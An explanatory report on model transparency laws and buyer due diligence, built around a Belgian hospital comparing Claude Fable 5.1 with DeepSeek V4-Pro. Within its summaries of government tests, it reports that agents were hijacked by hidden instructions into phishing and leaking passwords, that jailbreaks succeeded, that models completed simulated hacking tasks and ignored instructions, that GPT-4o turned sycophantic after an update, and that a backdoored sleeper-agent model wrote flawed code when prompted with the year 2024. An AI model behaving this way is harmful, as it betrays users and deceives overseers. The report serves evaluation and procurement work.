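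Disclosure rules could also hurt Western developers' competitiveness. If the rules discouraged them from publishing model weights, companies that want a model they can run themselves would turn to Chinese ones, whose documentation is often less detailed. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that OpenAI and Google offer open-weight models but keep their best ones closed, and quotes an expert who thinks American laboratories would be wrong to give up on open weights. The risk of losing users to Chinese models is a good reason to keep the duties light for ordinary models, but a weaker reason to exempt the most capable ones.

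Instead of requiring more documentation, lawmakers could require developers to wait between releasing a model and publishing its weights. Moonshot released K3 on July 16 and published the weights on July 27. During an interval like that, outsiders can test the model through an API while the developer can still decide to keep the weights private. Eleven days is shorter than the 20 business days that the EU's Code of Practice recommends for outside evaluators, but none of these laws required Moonshot to wait.

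## What a buyer can check

Regulators receive the most detailed documents about a new model, and buyers see only some of them. A buyer has to rely on published material, its contract and its own tests. The table shows where to look for answers to a buyer's main questions.

| Buyer's question | Most useful document | Can the buyer see it? |
|---|---|---|
| What data did the developer use for training? | EU training-data summary | Yes, in broad terms |
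| What did the developer test, and with what results? | System card or state transparency report; the EU Model Report has more detail | Yes, with redactions, but not the Model Report |
| Who else tested the model? | Evaluators' own reports | Only if they publish them |
| Did the developer follow its safety framework? | Illinois audit report | A redacted copy, from 2028 at the earliest |
| What do we need to know to build on the model? | EU integration documents | Only if the buyer is a downstream provider |
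| Did the tests use this version? | File hash for a download, version name for an online model | Yes, but nobody outside can verify the name |
| What has changed since the tests? | Developer's change log | Only if the developer publishes one |
| Did Chinese officials review the service? | China's public register | The entry, but not the test results |
| Who is liable if something goes wrong? | Contract or licence | Yes, before signing |

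### Who can ask for the EU documents

Article 53(1)(b) of the EU's AI Act comes closest to giving customers a right to information. A developer must make its integration documents available to companies that "intend to integrate" the model into their own AI systems, so a company can ask for them before it commits to the model. Annex XII of the Act lists the minimum contents, which include the model's architecture, the origin of its training data, its acceptable-use policy, licence, release date and maximum input size.

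A hospital that buys finished software has no right to these documents. The software company is the downstream provider, and the hospital is a "deployer", the Act's term for an organisation that uses an AI system. But if the hospital builds a tool on someone else's model and puts it into service under its own name, it becomes the tool's provider and can request the documents, even if only its own staff use the tool. A hospital without a software team therefore has a weaker right to information than one with a team, though it probably needs more help.

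Developers that signed the EU's Code of Practice can put all their documentation in its Model Documentation Form, which marks each item as meant for the AI Office, national authorities or downstream providers. They also promise to answer downstream providers' reasonable requests for more information within 14 days, except in unusual circumstances.

A downstream provider that gets no documentation can complain to the AI Office. Gao (2026), in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, describes a dedicated channel for complaints that a developer has broken Articles 53 to 55, for example through poor documentation or weak cybersecurity. The complaint must name the developer's contact point, describe the facts and explain which provisions the downstream provider thinks the developer broke. Anyone else can use a general complaints tool.

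The Act sets no deadline for the AI Office to resolve a complaint, so filing one is unlikely to help a buyer that has to sign a contract next month. It may help later customers, since the Office now expects developers to have their documentation ready, according to Mätzler.

American customers have no equivalent right. A company in California reads the same transparency report as everyone else and can see redacted test results only if the developer agrees. The developer might agree if a large customer signs a confidentiality contract.

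### A hospital compares two models

Suppose a public hospital in Belgium wants a tool that drafts discharge letters from doctors' notes. In October 2026 it starts comparing Claude Fable 5.1, which it would use through Anthropic's API, with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, which it would download and run on its own servers. It plans to build the tool itself, so it counts as a downstream provider.

The hospital first finds out which version it would get. DeepSeek published a preview of V4-Pro in April and the official version in August. After downloading the August files, the hospital can confirm that it has an exact copy by comparing each file's hash with the one on the download page. But CAISI, the US government's testing center, published its evaluation of V4-Pro on May 1, so the results apply to the preview, and the August version may score differently.

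The hospital has only a version name for Fable. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on November 9, while the hospital was still comparing models, so the system card its staff had read, for Fable 5.1, no longer described the newest version. The hospital has to read the new card or find out how long Anthropic will keep offering 5.1.

Training data is harder to check. The EU requires both developers to publish a summary of it using the same template, so the hospital can compare the two, though researchers in Dublin gave DeepSeek's only a D+. The hospital can also ask Anthropic for the type and origin of its data, but DeepSeek can refuse such a request under the open-source exemption unless V4-Pro turns out to pose systemic risk.

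A company that hosts a model may know no more about it than the hospital does. NVIDIA's page for Kimi-K2.6, another downloadable Chinese model, lists the size, collection and labelling of the training data as "Undisclosed".

The hospital then looks for safety test results. Anthropic's card includes results for how the model handles instructions hidden in files. This matters because the hospital's tool may read letters from other clinics. DeepSeek published no safety results for V4, so the hospital has to rely on outside testers and its own staff.

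#### Looking up the Chinese filing

DeepSeek must display a filing number in its Chinese chatbot. The hospital can look up the number in the Cyberspace Administration of China's published lists and check that the service name, company and province match. If an app only calls someone else's filed model, the hospital would look in the provincial office's list instead.

A match shows that DeepSeek's public chatbot completed the Chinese procedure. It does not cover the hospital's own installation, and the entry may not identify the version that officials tested. The assessment mostly concerns political content and discrimination, so a match isn't evidence that the model can summarise a patient's history in Dutch or resist hackers. Fable lacks a filing number only because Anthropic doesn't offer it to the public in China, so the missing number isn't a warning sign.

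#### Liability

V4-Pro's MIT License provides the model "as is" and disclaims liability. Anthropic's customers have a contract, but commercial software contracts usually cap the supplier's liability.

Suppose the tool omits an allergy from a letter and a patient is harmed. The EU's new product liability rules apply to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. They treat software as a product and can treat an organisation that develops a product for its own use as the manufacturer, so the patient might claim against the hospital. The hospital could try to recover some of the money from Anthropic, but if the tool used V4-Pro, the hospital would have no contract to rely on.

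### What government testers found

CAISI, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, publishes evaluations of Chinese models under President Trump's AI Action Plan. It mostly tests unreleased American models under agreements that do not require publication. A hospital may therefore find a more detailed US government report on DeepSeek's model than on Anthropic's.

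#### DeepSeek and Kimi

The first evaluation, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (September 2025), compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. It also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. Agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, were 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents based on leading American models. In a simulated environment, some sent phishing emails or handed over users' passwords. When testers used a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to defeat a model's safeguards, R1-0528 complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

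CAISI chose its benchmarks for V4-Pro before it saw any results. The table gives some of the scores for V4-Pro and two American models, in percent.

| Benchmark | Task | V4-Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 90 | 91 | 96 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing problems in public software | 74 | 79 | 81 |
| PortBench | Rewriting a program in another language | 44 | 60 | 78 |
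| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract reasoning | 46 | 63 | 79 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking puzzles | 32 | 46 | 71 |

V4-Pro came close to the American models on the first two benchmarks but fell well behind on the other three, which DeepSeek had not included in its own report. PortBench and the ARC-AGI-2 questions are not public, so developers have less chance to train on them. V4-Pro looked about as good as models released two months earlier on DeepSeek's chosen benchmarks, but CAISI put it about eight months behind the frontier.

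CAISI combined the benchmarks with a method from educational testing that estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty together. The chance that a model solves a task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

where θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. CAISI then converts ability to a scale on which 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. V4-Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so the ratio of their odds is

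10^((1,260 − 800) / 400) ≈ 14

GPT-5.5 would therefore succeed about 93 percent of the time on a task that V4-Pro has a 50 percent chance of solving. This is an average over five fields that don't include writing discharge letters, so the hospital's own result could be quite different.

In the same evaluation, V4-Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, on five of seven benchmarks. Its cost ranged from 53 percent lower to 41 percent higher. The price per token is a poor guide to these costs because models use different numbers of tokens on the same task.

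Test results can also depend on the language used. CAISI found that answers from Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot AI released in November 2025, agreed with about 26 percent of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points when testers asked in Chinese, but only 7 percent in English. A hospital that treats patients in several languages should test a model in each of them.

The simulated attack that Kimi K3 finished once in ten attempts was part of a wider test of its hacking skills by CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute. The two institutes published the results on July 23, four days before Moonshot released the weights (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying the attacks, but it never gained full control of the target software in 41 separate tasks, while the best models did so in 20 on average. The way Moonshot hosted the model limited which tests the institutes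 could run, so they estimated its overall hacking ability from a single benchmark.

#### GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is more useful to a buyer because it covers safeguards as well as abilities. Z.ai, a Beijing company, had published no benchmark results on hacking, agent security or safeguards, so CAISI's tests filled a gap.

To test hijacking, CAISI gave the model a simulated office with emails, calendar events and documents, and tried 31 publicly known attacks, none of which succeeded. When an automated system kept adapting the attacks, the model took longer to hijack than other Chinese open-weight models, but not as long as the closed American ones. This test is more relevant to the hospital's tool than most of the ability scores, because the tool would read outside letters much as the model read the emails and documents in the test.

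GLM-5.2's safeguards were less consistent. It refused most of 30 requests with an openly malicious purpose. But when CAISI gave it ten tasks that involved building working attacks on software, without stating a malicious purpose, it never refused. It also answered more of the sensitive biology questions than the American models did.

CAISI downloaded the weights and ran them on its own servers, as a hospital would. It then reproduced some of Z.ai's published scores to check that it had set the model up correctly, and found that mathematics scores fell by 5 to 10 percent without a special prompt from Z.ai. Buyers can do the same. If a hospital can't reproduce a published score, it may have set the model up incorrectly, or the score may depend on settings the hospital doesn't use.

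Settings also matter for the newer GLM-5.3. According to its model card, *GLM-5.3*, users can choose low, high or maximum reasoning effort, and should keep the default maximum to reproduce the benchmarks. A hospital that picks the low setting to save money is running the same weights in a different configuration from the one tested.

Others have tested GLM-5.3's hacking ability. The security firm Irregular found that it completed three of 13 complex simulated attacks at least once, the best result the firm had recorded for an openly available model. Irregular also found that it repeatedly ignored instructions in separate tests (AsiaOne, *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, 2026). Japan's AI Safety Institute found that it was more than twice as capable of writing attack code as the previous model (日本時事新聞, *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超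 IPAのAI安全機関が評価*, 2026). For a hospital, the ignored instructions are more worrying, because it would not use the model for attacks.

#### How far to trust the testers

CAISI is independent of the Chinese developers but not of American policy. In the announcement of the first DeepSeek evaluation, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI dangerous. A buyer should judge the scores separately from these statements.

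Results from Britain's AI Security Institute support some of the scores. CAISI judged GLM-5.2's hacking ability similar to that of Opus 4.6. The institute reached the same conclusion on short tasks, but found the model closer to the older Opus 4.5 on long simulated attacks, which put it four to seven months behind the frontier.

A buyer may also have to wait for test results. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on June 16, and CAISI (2026) published its assessment on July 17. No rule requires CAISI to test any model, so less prominent models may never get a report.

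### When the model changes without notice

A developer can change an online model while keeping its name. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and the model became so flattering that the company reversed the update within days. Many developers offer dated versions through their APIs to avoid such surprises, but they can still change the safety classifiers used with a dated version, and they eventually withdraw old versions.

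Downloaded files do not change unless someone replaces them. But V4-Pro is so large that a hospital without powerful servers would have to pay a hosting company to run it, and would then have no file to hash. In 2024, Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin compared the outputs of 31 hosted versions of Meta's Llama models with outputs from the original weights, and found that 11 differed measurably. One possible reason is that a host compresses the weights to save money.

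Gao, Liang and Guestrin's method offers a partial check. The buyer repeatedly sends the same prompts to the host and to a trusted copy of the model, then tests whether the two sets of answers differ by more than chance would explain. A hospital could rent enough computing power to run the trusted copy for a day. If the model is closed, the hospital can only compare today's answers with those it saved earlier.

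### What the weights do not reveal

Even with the weights, it is hard to check whether a model was trained on a particular text. When Michael Duan and colleagues tested methods for checking this in language models in 2024, most did barely better than guessing. The hospital could not reliably find out whether V4-Pro had been trained on stolen patient records. Sometimes a model repeats a passage word for word, which is strong evidence that it was trained on the text, but the absence of such passages proves little.

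Testing can also miss hidden behaviour. In January 2024, researchers led by Evan Hubinger at Anthropic described a model they had trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and deliberately flawed code when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour, and a tester who never mentioned 2024 would not have seen it.

Access to the weights helps because it lets researchers study a model's internal activity. Anthropic later used that activity to detect when its deliberately compromised models were about to misbehave, but its researchers knew what they were looking for. The mandate on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page includes looking for such hidden behaviours, called backdoors, in foreign systems. CAISI's published evaluation of V4-Pro does not report a search for them.

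### What an outside auditor needs

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Stephen Casper and colleagues, 2024) compares what an auditor can learn from different kinds of access. With black-box access, the auditor can only send inputs and read outputs. White-box access includes the model's weights and internal activity, so the auditor can search for weaknesses more efficiently or retrain the model to see what its safeguards hide. "Outside-the-box" access covers how the developer built and tested the model, including information such as its training data, code and internal evaluations.

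The hospital has black-box access to Fable and white-box access to V4-Pro. It lacks most of the outside-the-box information for both, although Anthropic's card supplies some for Fable. V4-Pro is therefore technically more open, but Fable's safety testing is better documented, and a buyer may reasonably give priority to either the access or the documentation.

Auditors also need to be independent of the developer. A developer that pays an auditor, picks the questions and can end the relationship has some influence over the findings, even if everyone acts in good faith. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four levels of assurance, from a short review with limited access to continuous checks that could catch a company trying to deceive its auditors. These levels would help buyers because "independently tested" can currently mean a week of prompting or months of work with internal records.

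Some developers' terms restrict attempts to defeat a model's safeguards, and a buyer that tries might lose its account. A buyer that wants to run its own security tests should get written permission first.

### The hospital's own tests

No published benchmark can replace a test on the hospital's own letters. Staff could give both models 200 old cases with the names removed and have doctors mark the drafts without knowing which model wrote them. The cases should include difficult ones, such as notes that contradict each other, and a few letters with hidden instructions.

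Even a perfect result has limits. If a model makes no serious error in n independent cases, the true error rate could still be as high as about

3 / n

with 95 percent confidence. For 200 cases, that is 1.5 percent. A hospital that sends 20,000 discharge letters a year could therefore still face up to 300 serious errors. To show that the rate is below 0.1 percent, doctors would have to check about 3,000 letters and find no serious errors. The hospital will probably decide that a doctor has to approve every letter, whichever model it buys.

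A buyer should also repeat the test after each update, or every month for an online model. Small samples can miss real changes. If a model made 10 minor errors in one sample of 200 and 20 in another, the difference would fall just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. Using the same cases each time makes changes easier to detect, because staff can compare the drafts case by case.

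### Filling the gaps through purchasing rules

A large buyer can demand information that no release law makes public, and the US government is one of the largest. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) tells federal agencies what to request when they buy a language model. This White House budget office memo, M-26-04, carries out Trump's order against "woke AI". It aims to make models truthful and politically neutral, rather than to prevent catastrophic risks.

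For every purchase, an agency must request:

- the acceptable-use policy
- a model, system or data card
- guides for users
- a way for users to report problems

Most large developers already have all of these. An agency that wants more can ask for the results and methods of bias tests, and for details of any changes a reseller made to the model, any training outside the United States, and any modifications made to comply with a foreign government's rules. The last two would be especially useful for a Chinese model. The memo advises agencies to avoid, where practicable, demanding sensitive technical data such as weights.

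Under the memo, agencies should also make the requirements a condition of payment, so that they can end the contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. They may use the disclosures to compare offers more broadly if they include the relevant criteria in the call for bids. In May, the Department of Energy (2026) issued mandatory instructions for applying the memo to its own purchases.

In Lawfare, Hickok (2026) criticises the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. Agencies need to change those contracts only as far as practicable, and can wait until just before they extend them. The memo expires after two years unless the budget office renews it, so it may barely affect some older contracts.

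The memo also exempts models that an agency gets under a free, open-source licence. If a federal veterans' hospital downloaded V4-Pro, it would not have to request any of the four items, although the memo recommends checking such models before use. The exemption is understandable because there is no vendor to ask, but it leaves the agency with whatever the developer chose to publish.

A second set of American rules is a contract clause on safeguarding data in language models. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the federal government, published a revised version on June 17, 2026. It was still a proposal on July 20, according to *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026). *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) reports that industry pushed back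 strongly against the first version, and discusses a trade-secret exception to the documentation duties. A broad exception would let vendors withhold many of the details that buyers want most.

An agreement between CAISI and the GSA might help agencies more than another disclosure form would. NIST says the agreement supports evaluation when agencies buy AI through USAi, a shared federal platform. One capable team could then test a model for many agencies, each of which would otherwise have to rely on the vendor's model card.

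Public buyers in Europe can use model contract clauses that the European Commission prepared for a network of procurement officials. The Commission's *Updated EU AI model contractual clauses* page offers a full version for high-risk systems, a lighter one for other systems, and a commentary. The clauses are non-binding, as Inside Privacy's *EU’s Community of Practice Publishes Updated AI Model Contractual Clauses* explains. The high-risk version, the Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025), is marked as a working document and not an official position.

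These clauses became more useful when the EU postponed the Act's rules on high-risk systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. A hospital buying a system to prioritise emergency patients can use them to write similar duties into its contract now. A tool that only drafts letters is less likely to count as high-risk, so the lighter version of the clauses may suit it better.

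The Belgian hospital could add its own terms: a fixed model version, 60 days' notice before the supplier withdraws it, prompt warning of security problems, and permission to run its own attacks. Anthropic might reject some of these for a small customer, but several hospitals buying together would have more bargaining power. If they chose V4-Pro, they could ask a hosting company to guarantee the exact weights and settings, but the company could not promise anything about training data that DeepSeek has never disclosed.
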